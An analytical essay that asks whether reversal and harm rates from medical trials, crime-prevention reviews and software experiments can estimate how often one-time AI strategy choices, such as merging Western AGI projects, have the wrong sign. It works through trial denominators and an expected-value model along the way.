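# Do reversal rates from randomized trials apply to AI strategy decisions?

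## The argument from trial results to AI strategy

Doctors sometimes write a treatment into guidelines and use it for years before anyone compares it properly with the alternative. When researchers run the comparison, the treatment may prove no better than the older or simpler care it replaced. Researchers call this a medical reversal. *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals reveals 396 medical reversals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) lists cases from nearly every branch of medicine. Counts of this kind yield a rate, and the argument extends that rate to other fields. If trained doctors with patients in front of them misjudged a sizeable share of what they did, people in fields that never run trials may do no better.

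AI strategy is such a field. An AI strategy judgment holds that a large, one-time choice about AI will make the outcome better. The choice may be a government policy, a grant, a research direction or a company's commitment. Whether the record of medical trials is evidence about how often these judgments are wrong about the direction of the effect depends first on what a trial does.

### How a trial can overturn a trusted practice

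A patient who recovers after taking a drug might have recovered without it, or done better on something else. Her doctor can't tell from the recovery alone, because it doesn't show the counterfactual, the course the illness would have taken otherwise. *The ethics of clinical trials* explains that randomized trials use a control group to answer this "what if" question. One group receives the treatment, the other does not, and the researchers compare the two.

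A randomized trial assigns patients to groups by chance. *Does Random Treatment Assignment Cause Harm to Research Participants?* gives the example of treated patients who are all elderly men and controls who are all young women. A difference in results could then come from age or sex rather than the treatment. Random allocation makes the groups alike on average, even in ways that nobody measured. It also makes it possible to hide from doctors and patients who is getting which treatment, so that their hopes do not bias the results.

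The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, or CAST, is the standard example of a trial that revealed a harmful practice. Leefmann (2021) recounts the background in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*. A heart attack often leaves the heart prone to extra beats, which can degenerate into the chaotic electrical activity that causes sudden death. Large epidemiological studies linked between 25% and 50% of sudden cardiac deaths to irregular rhythms. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, so doctors prescribed them widely in the belief that they would save lives. CAST began in 1987 to test that belief. In April 1989, the investigators stopped the part of the trial that used two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many of the treated patients were dying. NEJM Journal Watch (1991) reported that, in the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%)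 had died after an average of ten months, against 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%).

No single doctor could have seen this. At those rates, a cardiologist with fifty such patients on the drugs would lose about four of them in ten months, compared with about two without the drugs. Some deaths are expected after a heart attack, so the extra two would not have stood out. Doctors lacked feedback, meaning information about the outcome of a judgment that arrives soon and clearly enough to correct the next one. The monitor quickly and clearly showed that the extra beats had gone, but their absence turned out to be a poor stand-in for survival.

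Confidence can also prevent a trial. Harford (2020), in *Why experiments matter and why we hate them*, describes the use of steroids for head injury, where the benefit looked so obvious that a trial seemed unethical. Researchers overcame the objection, ran the CRASH trial, and found that the steroids raised the risk of death.

In both cases the doctors had the sign wrong. The sign of an action is whether its net effect is good (positive) or bad (negative), whatever its size. The term "reversal" covers more than such cases. Herrera-Perez and colleagues define a reversal as a practice that randomized trials have found to be no better than a prior or lesser standard of care. One of their examples is the padded hip protector, which doctors prescribed to prevent fractures in old people. In the trial, 18 of 276 people who were prescribed a protector broke a hip, against 20 of 285 who got only information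 about risk and bone health. This is a null result, meaning the trial detected no difference between the intervention and its comparison. It counts as a reversal just as the heart drugs do, although we can't infer from those fractures that the protectors hurt anyone.

The wrong-sign rate matters more for a decision about AI. It is the share of actions believed to be beneficial that do more harm than good. The heart drugs would count towards it, but on that evidence the hip protectors would not.

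Evans, Thornton and Chalmers (2011) warn in *Testing Treatments* that, without fair tests, doctors may also dismiss helpful treatments as useless. A count of reversals leaves out those errors. This matters for AI because rejecting a policy is as much a judgment as supporting it.

### An AI strategy judgment

Some AI governance plans would concentrate advanced AI development in fewer projects. In the most discussed version, Western countries would merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note from an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines the consequences of a single project, nearly all of which could turn out to be good or bad.

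A single project would have no domestic rivals, and so less reason to skimp on safety. But companies also compete to look responsible, and a merger would end that too. Pooling computing power could lengthen the American lead over China, which would leave more room to slow down at the dangerous moment, but it could also prompt China to merge its own projects and speed up. A single project would have fewer systems to guard and more money to guard them with, but it would also be a more valuable target and attract more serious attempts at theft. If it worked closely with the government, it would hold power that no competitor could check, which raises the risk of a coup.

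Forethought finds it "very unclear" whether centralising is good or bad overall, but tentatively guesses that it is net bad because it concentrates power. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) returns to the broader question and discusses the pros and cons of a joint project among countries.

Suppose a legislator reads all this and backs the merger, confident that it will make the world safer. Her judgment about AI strategy is harder to check than the cardiologists' judgment was. If the United States merges its projects, she can't observe what would have happened had it kept them separate, so she has no control group.

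The merger also happens only once, whereas CAST needed well over a thousand patients before the difference in deaths became clear. Even if she knew the outcome was good, she would learn little about her judgment from it. Suppose one adviser is right 87% of the time and another 60%. A single success is only 1.45 times as likely to come from the better adviser as from the worse one, so it is weak evidence about which of them she has been listening to.

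She also lacks an agreed measure of the outcome, such as the deaths that CAST counted. Forethought asks whether to prefer a world in which the United States is more likely to reach AGI before China but also more likely to become a dictatorship, and there is no common unit for weighing one against the other. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the funder Open Philanthropy and now works at the AI company Anthropic, contrasts AI with global health in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025. He says almost everyone in global health wants fewer children to die of preventable disease, whereas in AI some coalition is trying to do the opposite of whatever a person is trying to do.

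Feedback would come late, if at all. Some signs would arrive early, such as whether the companies really merged or whether attempted thefts increased, but linking them to the final outcome involves the same kind of guess as linking extra heartbeats to death. These problems apply to the large, one-time choices about AI, but not to every AI decision. Karnofsky stresses in the same interview that much technical safety work now has measurable results.

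### The argument in steps

The argument from medicine to AI strategy goes as follows.

1. Medical experts were confident that many established practices helped patients.
2. When researchers put such practices to randomized trials, the trials overturned a known share of them.
3. People who make AI strategy judgments are no better placed than those medical experts were.
4. Therefore AI strategy judgments have the wrong sign at least as often as trials overturned established medical practices.

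The argument deserves to be taken seriously because believers in the heart drugs had a mechanism, large studies and an effect they could see on a monitor. Nobody has as much support for the claim that one AGI project would be safer than several. The argument also doesn't depend on a theory of why experts err. AI strategists only have to give some reason to expect that they will do better than doctors did, and having thought carefully is a weak reason, since the cardiologists had too. But the argument counts against confident views, and someone who agrees with Forethought that centralising is probably bad but might well be good has already allowed for a large chance of being wrong.

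A critic can dispute the argument in three places.

*What the share measures.* Step 2 is about practices that trials overturned, which include those with null results, while step 4 is only about wrong signs. If most reversals are null results, like the one for hip protectors, a reversal rate overstates how often doctors did harm, perhaps by a lot. The share is also unsettled. The two best-known published figures are 13%, from Herrera-Perez and colleagues, and 40%, from *A decade of reversal* (2013), and they differ partly because the reviewers used different denominators.

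*Whether the share carries over.* Step 3 treats medical practices as a reference class for AI strategy. A reference class is a set of past cases that people use to estimate the probability of an outcome in a new case, and the outcome's frequency in that set is its base rate. Almost any new case belongs to many reference classes. The merger of AGI projects is a government reorganisation, a move in an arms race and an industrial policy, and each of those classes could have its own base rate. Even within medicine, the cases are less uniform than step 1 implies. Leefmann, drawing on the philosopher Bennett Holman, describes how drug companies helped produce the apparent agreement about the heart drugs. They supported the cardiologist who led the expert panel on how to test such drugs, and he blocked critical discussion of the underlying hypothesis. Bernard Lown, a prominent advocate of that hypothesis,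 had warned that only a minority of patients needed their extra beats suppressed. If marketing produced part of the confidence that CAST undermined, the case is a poor guide to experts who reach a view independently and a better guide to fields where interested companies fund the discussion.

*Whether AI strategy has a rate at all.* Step 4 assumes that AI strategy has a reversal rate. A rate requires a set of cases whose outcomes someone can determine, and the outcomes that matter most to AI strategists may lie decades or centuries ahead. *Quotes: Recent discussions of backfire risks in AI safety*, a post that collects warnings about ways safety work could do damage, takes the sceptical view that it may be impossible to weigh the good and bad effects precisely enough to call an intervention positive or negative in expectation without an arbitrary judgement. This differs from putting the chance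 of a wrong sign at 50%, because someone who accepts the sceptical view has no probability to calculate with.

### Why the number matters

Suppose for the moment that a probability is available. Let *q* be the probability that an action has the sign its supporters believe it has. If they are right, the action brings a gain of size *G*. If they are wrong, it brings a loss of size *L*. The expected value, the average of the two results weighted by their probabilities, is

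*qG* − (1 − *q*)*L*.

The action is worth taking, compared with doing nothing, when this is above zero. Setting it equal to zero and solving for *q* gives the break-even point:

*q* = *L* / (*G* + *L*).

When the possible gain and the possible loss are equally large, an action has positive expected value if it is more likely to be right than wrong. That value falls quickly as the probability of being wrong rises, because each percentage point that moves from right to wrong removes a point of gain and adds a point of loss. The table gives the expected value, as a multiple of *G*, for three probabilities of a wrong sign. The 13% and 40% are the published reversal rates, and 49% represents Karnofsky's view that work on AI is close to a coin toss.

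| Probability of a wrong sign | Loss a third of the gain | Loss equal to the gain | Loss three times the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| 40% | 0.47 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| 49% | 0.35 | 0.02 | −0.96 |

In the middle column, an action keeps 74% of its hoped-for value at the lowest rate and 2% at the highest. A policy that takes resources worth a twentieth of *G* to bring about would be well worth pursuing at 13%, still worthwhile at 40%, and not worthwhile at 49%. The right-hand column applies if mistakes in AI do much more harm than successes do good. In that column, an action needs a 75% chance of being right to break even, so one with a 40% chance of being wrong does expected harm even though it is more likely to help than to hurt.

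The reversal rate also determines how much it is worth to learn the sign of the effect before acting. Someone who learned the sign first and acted only if it was positive would expect *qG*, which is (1 − *q*)*L* more than they would expect from acting without knowing it. With equal stakes, this advantage is 0.13*G* at the lowest rate and 0.49*G* at the highest, where acting without knowing the sign is worth almost nothing. The advantage is unavailable if no research can reveal the sign.

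The table uses 13% and 40% only to show the stakes. Neither is an estimate of how often AI strategy judgments go wrong, or even of how often medical practices do harm, because a reversed practice may have had no effect. The formula above leaves out this possibility. To include it, let *r* be the probability of a reversal and *h* the probability of a reversal that involves real harm. The expected value becomes (1 − *r*)*G* − *hL*. If *G* and *L* are equal and the reversal rate is 40%, the expected value is 20% of *G* when every reversal is harmful, 40% when half are, and 60% when none are.

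## What randomized trials count as a reversal

Vinay Prasad and Adam Cifu worked on both of the reviews that produced the two best-known reversal rates, 13% and 40%. Anyone who applies one of these rates to AI strategy is also relying on the denominator the reviewers used.

### Where 13% and 40% come from

*A decade of reversal* reviewed all 2,044 original articles published in the New England Journal of Medicine from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 1,344 concerned a medical practice, 981 of them a new practice and 363 an established one. The review classified an article as a replacement if a new practice surpassed the standard of care (756 articles) and as "back to the drawing board" if it did not (165). It classified an article as a reaffirmation if an established practice did better than a lesser standard (138) and as a reversal if it did no better (146). The other 139 articles were inconclusive.

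The published 40% is the 146 reversals divided by the 363 tests of established practices. Dividing by all 1,344 articles on a practice gives 11%. Of the 363 tests, 79 neither reversed nor reaffirmed the practice, and excluding them raises the reversal rate to 51%. The 11% and 51% are my calculations from the published counts.

Herrera-Perez and colleagues covered JAMA and the Lancet from 2003 to 2017 and the New England Journal from 2011 to 2017. They found 7,036 original articles, of which 3,017 reported randomized trials of a medical practice. They set aside 1,373 trials of novel practices, which doctors used only within clinical trials. Of the remaining 1,644 trials, which tested established practices, 1,229 had positive or inconclusive results and 415 looked like reversals. They then checked these against systematic reviews, which gather all the trials on a question by a fixed method,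 and dropped 19 reversals that a review refuted. The remaining 396 are 6% of all the articles, 13% of the randomized trials and 24% (calculated here) of the trials of established practices.

The argument about AI strategy concerns practices that experts already trusted, and for those the reversal rates were 24% and 40% in the two reviews. The 13% has the wrong denominator for this argument because it includes trials of novel practices, which can't produce a reversal whatever they find. Including them lowers the rate without adding any information about how often trusted practices fail. If the journals had published twice as many trials of new drugs, the 13% would have been lower even though nobody's judgment was better.

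That gap is still wide, and the counts don't fully explain it. The journals and years differ, and the reviewers may have defined "established" differently. In *A decade of reversal*, 27% of the articles on a practice tested an established one, compared with 54% of the trials in the later review. The later review also has no figure equivalent to the 51%, because it reports positive and inconclusive results together. If 22% of its tests of established practices were inconclusive, as in the earlier review, reversals would make up about 31% of the conclusive tests.

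A merged Western AGI project would be a new practice, so even these rates fit it poorly. In *A decade of reversal*, new practices did much better than established ones. Of the articles that tested a new practice, 77% found it superior to the standard of care and only 17% found it no better. But a new treatment usually reaches a large trial only after laboratory work and smaller trials have eliminated weaker candidates, and leading journals may prefer to publish successes. AI strategy proposals go through no comparable filter, so the 17% probably understates how often they would fail.

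### How a practice gets onto the list

A reviewer who calls something a reversal has to decide that the practice was established and that the trial went against it. Herrera-Perez and colleagues treated a practice as established if guidelines recommended it or if they could show that doctors used it outside trials. Their paper's referees asked whether this was too permissive, since some of the practices may never have been widely used. Herrera-Perez and colleagues called this "a fair point" and replied that use might range from some to nearly total. They would have had to search administrative databases for every practice to settle the matter, and they did not do so.

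One of the reversals concerns giving vitamin A to newborns in poor countries. An international consultative group supported the supplements, but the World Health Organization had found the evidence insufficient to recommend them. Their failure in a trial is weaker evidence about confident experts than CAST was, because the leading authority had declined to endorse them.

The rule for a negative result also requires evidence that the practice works. A trial counted against a practice if it missed its primary outcome, the result that investigators choose as the main test, or if it measured an outcome such as death or quality of life and did not show a statistically significant advantage. A practice that helps a little can therefore be counted as a reversal because the trial was too small to detect the benefit.

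Herrera-Perez and colleagues' list of reversals may include practices that do help, whose supporters were right about the direction of the effect. Breast cancer screening for women in their forties is one possible example. In the trial they cite, investigators assigned 160,921 women aged 39 to 41 to yearly mammograms or usual care. After an average of almost eleven years, the risk of dying of breast cancer was 17% lower in the screened group. The data were compatible with anything from a 34% reduction to a 4% increase, so the difference was not statistically significant and screening was listed as a reversal. Nicotine patches for pregnant smokers are also listed, although 9.4% of the women given real patches quit, compared with 7.6% of those given placebo patches.

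Systematic reviews provide a partial check on the 396 reversals. They confirmed 209 (53%) and were inconclusive on 109, and the search found no reviews for the other 78. The confirmed reversals are 13% of the 1,644 trials of established practices. This matches the headline figure only by coincidence, because the two percentages measure different things.

### Null results and harm

Three trials on the list show the range of results that count as a "reversal." In Ghana, investigators gave about 11,500 newborns vitamin A and a similar number a placebo. Mortality was 24.5 per 1,000 with the vitamin and 21.8 per 1,000 without it. Chance could easily produce that difference, so this is a null result, but it does not establish that vitamin A is harmless. The data are compatible with anything from 5% fewer deaths to 33% more, and the observed difference, if real, would mean 27 extra deaths per 10,000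 babies.

Compression stockings were supposed to prevent blood clots in the legs of people who had just had a stroke. Clots formed in 10% of the 1,265 patients who wore thigh-length stockings and in 10.5% of the 1,262 who did not. This is another null result on the main outcome, but 5% of the patients with stockings had adverse events, compared with 1% of the others. The net effect of the stockings was therefore negative, even though the trial did not find that they made clots more common.

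The trial of wearable fitness devices did find that the practice backfired. It enrolled 470 adults in a weight-loss programme with a low-calorie diet, more exercise and counselling. Some recorded their progress on a website and others used a wearable device. After two years, the website group had lost 5.9 kg on average and the device group 3.5 kg. The device group still lost weight, so the device looks harmful compared with the website but might look helpful compared with no programme. A judgment about AI strategy also depends on the alternative. A single AGI project, for example, could be safer than a race among five companies but more dangerous than a race between two.

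Herrera-Perez and colleagues print summaries of 20 selected reversals, which give a rough idea of the mix. In four, the practice did worse on a main outcome:

- wearable devices for weight loss;
- drug-releasing eye implants for uveitis, an inflammation inside the eye, which left patients with poorer sight after seven years than drugs that act on the whole body;
- automated chest compression after cardiac arrest, where 3.1% of patients left hospital with good brain function, against 7.5% after manual compression;
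- coronary bypass surgery on a beating heart, where the risk of death over five years was 28% higher than with a heart-lung machine.

In fifteen of the others, the trial found no difference on the main outcome. The remaining case is hormone therapy after menopause, where the trials found a mix of risks and benefits that fits neither category. Some of the sorting is debatable. The sleeping pill zopiclone is among the fifteen because it did no better than a placebo, but it did worse than cognitive behavioural therapy, a form of psychotherapy.

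Four harmful cases out of twenty can't tell us how often reversals involve harm, because the reviewers chose the examples to represent different kinds of practice and branches of medicine, not at random. Even in a random sample, four out of twenty would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 6% to 44%. Beating-heart surgery also appears twice, once for a trial of 2,203 patients that found more deaths and once for a trial of 4,752 that found no difference. The 396 reversals therefore cover fewer than 396 separate practices, and the same practice can count as harmful or not depending on the trial.

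Herrera-Perez and colleagues don't report how many of their 396 reversals involved harmful practices. They told the referees that they had coded significantly harmful practices as "negative", along with other practices that missed their primary endpoint.

Sorting by the main outcome can also understate harm. Three of the fifteen practices that made no difference to that outcome had significant side effects: the stockings, early delivery for women whose waters break before term, and catheters in the pulmonary artery for heart failure. Adding them to the four brings the count to seven of twenty. Other practices on the list cost money or put patients through an operation. By one estimate, more than 465,000 Americans a year have surgery for torn knee cartilage (meniscus). In patients who also had knee arthritis, the trial found that surgery improved physical function no more than physical therapy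 did. Whether a null result counts as a wrong sign therefore depends on whether we include everything the practice required, such as money and surgery.

### How often researchers have measured harm

No review reports a wrong-sign rate. Several studies have counted something closer to it than reversals.

*Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective* (Howick, Koletsi and colleagues, 2022) examined a random sample of Cochrane's widely trusted reviews of medical evidence, covering 35% of those published between January 2008 and March 2021. From these it took 1,567 interventions that researchers had compared with a placebo, no treatment or usual care. The reviews had measured harms for only 577 of the interventions and found statistically significant evidence of harm for 127. That is 8.1% of all the interventions, and works out to 22% of the 577.

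Neither the 8.1% nor the 22% is a wrong-sign rate, because Howick and colleagues recorded the first harm that each review listed, which could be a side effect worth tolerating. A drug that saves lives and causes nausea would be among the 127. Where the harm was death, they found a significant increase for 2 of 40 interventions. To get 8.1%, they counted interventions as harmless if the reviews hadn't measured harms. The 22% may be too high because researchers look for side effects where they expect them. The reviews measured harms for 53% of the drugs but only 11% of the behavioural and psychological interventions, which have more in common with AI policies.

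*Cochrane systematic reviews as a source of information for practice and trials* examined 852 new and updated reviews published in the same library in 2010 and 2011. In 16.3% of them, the reviewers concluded that an intervention should not be used or could not be recommended. This higher figure is easy to misread because it includes interventions that merely failed to help.

*When crime prevention harms* (Welsh and Rocque, 2014) counts the harmful results in 15 systematic reviews from the Campbell Collaboration, which does for social programmes roughly what Cochrane does for medicine. The reviews covered 574 studies, some randomized and some not, all of which compared people in a programme with a control group. Of the 645 measured effects on crime, 232 were favourable, 391 were null and 22 (3.4%) were harmful, meaning that people in the programme offended significantly more than the controls.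 The harmful results came from 3.8% of the studies.

The rate of harm varied widely by type of programme. Two of the seven studies of Scared Straight, which tries to deter young offenders by showing them prison, found harm, as did five of the 32 studies of boot camps. None of the 55 studies of early parent training found harm. Fifteen of the 22 harmful results came from dissertations and unpublished government reports, so a search limited to published work would have found only seven. The medical counts may miss harmful results for the same reason, because they rest on a few leading journals.

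Welsh and Rocque do not equate one harmful result with a harmful programme. Ten of the 22 studies reported null or positive effects on other outcomes. Chance could also account for many of the 22. At the usual 5% significance threshold, about 2.5% of programmes with no effect will appear harmful by chance, or about 16 of 645 if none had any effect. An apparent harm can also disappear over time. Three years after a programme for boys in Montréal, mothers rated the treated boys as more delinquent than the controls, but teachers' ratings and the boys' own reports showed no such harm, nor did later follow-ups.

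Software companies report by far the highest share of harmful results. In an online A/B test, a company randomly shows users either the current version of a product or a changed one, and compares a target metric such as revenue per user. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reported that only a third of the ideas tested at Microsoft improved the metric they were meant to improve. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) reported that another third of the experiments had neutral results and the remaining third had negative ones. At Google and Bing, Microsoft's search engine, only 10% to 20% of experiments had positive results.

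These tests suit the question better than the medical trials in two ways. Teams build features because they believe in them, which the wrong-sign rate requires, and Bing tests about 80% of proposed changes, which leaves less room for bias in choosing what to test. But most of the changes are small and easy to undo, and the thirds are round figures from people who ran or studied the experiments, with no published list of cases. Kohavi and Thomke also describe the opposite error, in which managers underrated a good idea. Managers at Bing gave low priority to a new way of displaying ad headlines, and it waited more than six months for a test. It raised revenue by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States.

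A metric may also move in the opposite direction from what the company wants. Kohavi and colleagues describe a bug in a Bing experiment that gave users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and the advertisements looked better beside the bad results. Bing's executives had made its share of searches and its revenue their long-term goals, so the bug counted as a success by those measures. Over time, users would have left for a competitor. Bing's experimenters instead made visits per user a key part of their criterion for judging experiments. If they had kept the old measures, they would have approved changes that drove users away.

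### Detected harm and the wrong-sign rate

Test size explains part of the gap between 3.4% in crime prevention and a third at Microsoft. Few changes have exactly zero effect, and a large enough test will reveal most small effects as gains or losses. Microsoft's experiments typically include hundreds of thousands of users, and sometimes tens of millions. Even the crime studies that detected harm averaged only about 830 participants for adults and 660 for juveniles, so smaller harms would have appeared as null results.

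If the clear results are correct, the true wrong-sign rate lies between the share of clear harms and that share plus the share of null results. For crime prevention, the range is 3.4% to 64%. If half of the null results are really small harms and half are small benefits, the rate is 34%. For Microsoft, the range is 33% to 67%, and the same assumption gives 50%. Many of these small harms would be trivial, so a rate that includes them overstates the danger unless the calculation also includes the size of each loss.

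The table lists each rate and what it counts. "Calculated" marks rates derived from published counts. An average of the rows would mean little because they count different things, and combining fields requires further assumptions about how similar the fields are.

| Field and source | What was counted | Denominator | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, *A decade of reversal* | 146 reversals | 1,344 articles on a medical practice | 11% (calculated) |
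| | | 363 tests of established practices | 40% |
| | | 284 conclusive tests of established practices | 51% (calculated) |
| Medicine, Herrera-Perez and colleagues | 396 reversals | 7,036 original articles | 6% |
| | | 3,017 randomized trials | 13% |
| | | 1,644 trials of established practices | 24% (calculated) |
| Medicine, Howick and colleagues | 127 interventions with significant harm on the first-listed harm outcome | 1,567 interventions | 8.1% |
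| | | 577 interventions with harms measured | 22% (calculated) |
| Crime prevention, Welsh and Rocque | 22 significantly harmful effects on crime | 645 measured effects | 3.4% |
| | | 574 studies | 3.8% |
| Software, Kohavi and Thomke | Experiments with negative results | Online experiments at Microsoft | About a third |

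## Which practices get tested, and what happens to untested confidence

The rates in the table cover only practices that somebody chose to test, and those practices weren't chosen at random. Hayes, Kaestner and colleagues (2018), in *Most medical practices are not parachutes*, put the number of medical practices at 80,000 or more. Herrera-Perez and colleagues found 1,644 trials of established practices, which can cover at most about 2% of that total. From these numbers alone, the share of all practices that a trial would reverse could be anywhere from 0.5%, if every untested practice works, to over 98%, if none does. Narrowing that range requires knowing how the tested practices differ from the rest.

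### Doubt and money

Large trials are expensive, so researchers tend to run them where the answer is in dispute. Critics had questioned the safety of pulmonary artery catheters before the trial that produced unfavorable results, and earlier trials of hip protectors had given mixed results. Doctors accepted stitches for large wounds without a trial. A reversal rate therefore probably overstates how often doctors are wrong overall. Suppose trials would overturn 30% of the practices that experts dispute and 5% of those they don't. Researchers who test only disputed practices will report a rate of 30%, but if those practices are a fifth of the total, the rate for all practices is 10%.

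Editors may push the published reversal rate up further, since the failure of a trusted treatment is newsworthy. Early stopping can also raise it. *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation* (1976) points out that investigators may stop a trial while it is still small if the treatments differ strikingly. Fewer of the large published trials then involve a real difference, so a larger share of them have null results, though this matters only when the differences are extreme.

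Industry funding may bias the reversal rate in the opposite direction. Industry alone paid for 9% of the trials behind the 396 reversals and shared the cost of another 22%, while it funded 35% to 49% of the trials on the main American register between 2006 and 2014. One explanation is that companies avoid testing products that already sell, which would keep some failures out of the count and make the rate too low. Another is that the trials companies pay for tend to come out in their favour. Herrera-Perez and colleagues don't break down funding for the trials that did not end in reversal, so their figures can't distinguish between these explanations.

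### Equipoise and the even split

Ethics boards also limit which practices get tested. They expect equipoise, which is real uncertainty among experts about which group in a trial will do better. Without that uncertainty, half the patients would be getting care that their doctors believed to be worse.

To see what happens under this rule, Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues (2012) analyzed 743 publicly funded trials with 297,744 patients in *New treatments compared to established treatments in randomized trials*. They found that very slightly more than half of the new treatments did better than the established ones. The pattern held across five decades of trials, according to the University of South Florida (2012), where the research team was based. According to PharmaTimes' *Limited comparative efficacy is good for trial ethics, find Cochrane researchers*, the researchers saw the result as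 good news for trial ethics because it suggests that the uncertainty was real.

For the same reason, the even split is weak evidence of how often experts are right when they feel sure. If doctors are right about 50% of the treatments they call uncertain, and ethics boards approve trials only of those treatments, the results will split evenly whether the doctors are right about 95% or only 60% of the treatments they are confident in.

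Djulbegovic and colleagues note that the sample represents less than 1% of all randomized trials and excludes those with commercial sponsors. Still, its success rate is far below the 77% for new practices in *A decade of reversal*. Different definitions of success may explain some of the gap, but such a gap would also appear if a leading journal preferred to publish trials of treatments that worked.

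An earlier study of cancer trials by Djulbegovic's group, summarised by the news service HealthDay, shows how an even split can hide the size of the effects. Only 30% of the trials had statistically significant results, and the new treatment did better in 80% of those. The new treatment was therefore significantly better in 24% of all trials and significantly worse in 6%, while the other 70% found no statistically significant difference. The researchers concluded that 25% to 50% of new cancer treatments that reach randomized trials succeed.

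### Screening before the large trial

Laboratory work and smaller trials had already screened those cancer drugs, so their success rate is the rate for the survivors.

How much lower the rate would be without screening depends on how well the screening works. Let *s* be the chance that a treatment that works gets through and *f* the chance that one that doesn't work gets through. Then

odds of success after screening = odds of success before screening × *s*/*f*.

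If half of the treatments in large trials succeed, the odds after screening are 1 to 1. Suppose that screening passes 80% of the treatments that work and 20% of those that don't. Then the odds before screening were 1 to 4, so only 20% of the original candidates worked. If treatments that work were ten times as likely to pass as those that don't, the figure would be 9%, and if they were only twice as likely, it would be 33%.

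Bing tests most of its proposed changes, so its low success rate shows roughly how often ideas succeed when they get little screening before a test. The lack of screening can't be the whole explanation, because improvements are harder to find in a product that engineers have refined for years. Changes that have no effect also count as failures here. Unscreened ideas should fail more often than screened ones, but how many of the extra failures do harm depends on what the screening would have caught.

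### Practices that seemed too obvious to test

The strongest objection is that doctors don't test some practices because they already know the answer. In 2003, Gordon Smith and Jill Pell published a joke paper in the *BMJ* pointing out that nobody had run a randomized trial of parachutes. Doctors who thought it would be absurd to test their own favoured treatments began to cite it.

Hayes and colleagues checked whether those doctors were right. They searched the 822 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the joke by early 2016 for ones that compared a specific medical practice to a parachute. They found 35 and looked for randomized trials of each practice. They found none for 13 of the practices. For the other 22, trials supported the practice in six cases, rejected it in five and gave mixed results in five. Investigators had halted the trials in two cases, and four had no results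 yet.

The rejected practices included giving deworming drugs to children in areas where worms are common, and monitoring the pressure inside the skull after a severe head injury. A "rejected" practice could be either useless or harmful, so the study's rejection rate doesn't show how often practices did harm.

A follow-up, *The use and meaning of the parachute metaphor in biomedicine*, repeated the exercise for articles published between April 2016 and September 2020. It found 21 more claims, 14 of them about practices with completed trials.

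| Result | Articles to early 2016 | April 2016 to September 2020 | Both periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials supported the practice | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Trials gave mixed results | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Trials rejected the practice | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| No trial results | 19 | 7 | 26 |
| All claims | 35 | 21 | 56 |

Of the 30 claims with results, trials clearly supported 37% and rejected 40%. That is a poor record for practices that someone had publicly called too obvious to test. But the numbers are small and the claims overlap. Three of the 12 rejections concern stents for narrowed kidney arteries, which different articles defended in 2011, 2014 and 2019.

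Hayes and colleagues go further and suggest that a supposed parachute is no more likely to work than a typical treatment in a trial. They count mixed results as positive, which gives 11 successes out of 22, and compare this with Djulbegovic's figure of just over half. However, the 22 include six practices without results. Without those six, the success rate is 69% if mixed results count as successes and 38% if they don't. We therefore can't tell from these data whether practices that people are confident in are more likely to work than typical treatments.

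Some trials also didn't test the claim they were matched with. In the follow-up, one article claimed that scanning critically ill patients is common sense. The trial that supposedly refuted it compared an immediate whole-body scan with conventional imaging and selective scans, so it didn't test whether to scan at all. Such mismatches also helped the defenders. A trial in patients with a bone marrow disorder counted as support for using a drug against low platelet counts caused by chemotherapy.

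Doubt also influenced which practices entered this sample. Authors usually make the parachute comparison when asked for a trial, and nobody needs to defend putting a patient who can't breathe on a ventilator. The 13 practices without trials include mechanical ventilation for injured lungs and surgery for bleeding between the skull and the brain. Even if all 13 work, the five rejections are still 14% of the original 35 claims.

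Defenders of the kidney stents also objected that doctors may keep the patients who would benefit most out of a trial because they are unwilling to leave those patients' treatment to chance. In 2018, Robert Yeh and colleagues made this point with an actual trial of parachutes, which found no benefit because the participants jumped from a plane parked on the ground. If doctors do keep such patients out, trials will reverse some practices that work for those patients. However, defenders of any treatment that fails a trial could make the same objection, and according to the follow-up, no trial has shown that the stents improve outcomes in any group of patients.

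### When an effect is large enough to skip the trial

Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007), in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, list treatments that doctors accepted without randomized trials, including insulin for diabetes, ether for anaesthesia and pressure to stop bleeding. The paper proposes judging whether a trial is needed by the ratio of the change after treatment (the signal) to what would have happened anyway (the noise).

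One of their examples is a child with a bead stuck in a nostril. The mother covers the other nostril and blows into the child's mouth, and the bead comes out within ten seconds. If it had been stuck for two hours, it had stayed put through 720 periods of ten seconds. Counting half an event for those two hours, to avoid dividing by zero, gives a rate ratio of

1 ÷ (0.5/720) = 1,440.

One success could be luck, but a published series reported that the method worked for 15 of 19 children. Glasziou and colleagues consider that enough to recommend it.

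Under one proposed rule, an effect is very likely real if the rate ratio is above 10 and the probability of seeing such a difference by chance is below 1%. The threshold comes from simulations of confounding, which occurs when treated and untreated patients differ in some other way that affects the outcome. Such a difference usually has to be implausibly strong to produce a ratio beyond 5 to 10. Studies without randomization misled doctors about hormone therapy after menopause and beta carotene supplements, but the relative risks in those cases were only around 2.

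Few of the practices compared to parachutes come close to this threshold. The two citation studies give effect sizes for ten of the claims that trials supported, and the ratio between the treated and untreated groups exceeds 10 in only two. In vitro fertilisation raised the live birth rate from 1% to 29%, and the platelet drug raised the response rate from 3% to 47%. The other eight ratios are below 2.5. Those eight treatments were valuable, but their defenders could not have safely inferred the benefit from watching patients.

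The threshold has to apply to the outcome that matters. The heart drugs in CAST clearly reduced extra beats, but they increased deaths by a factor of about 2.4. Glasziou and colleagues similarly note that hearing aids improve hearing at once, but that their effect on social life is slow and needs a trial to measure.

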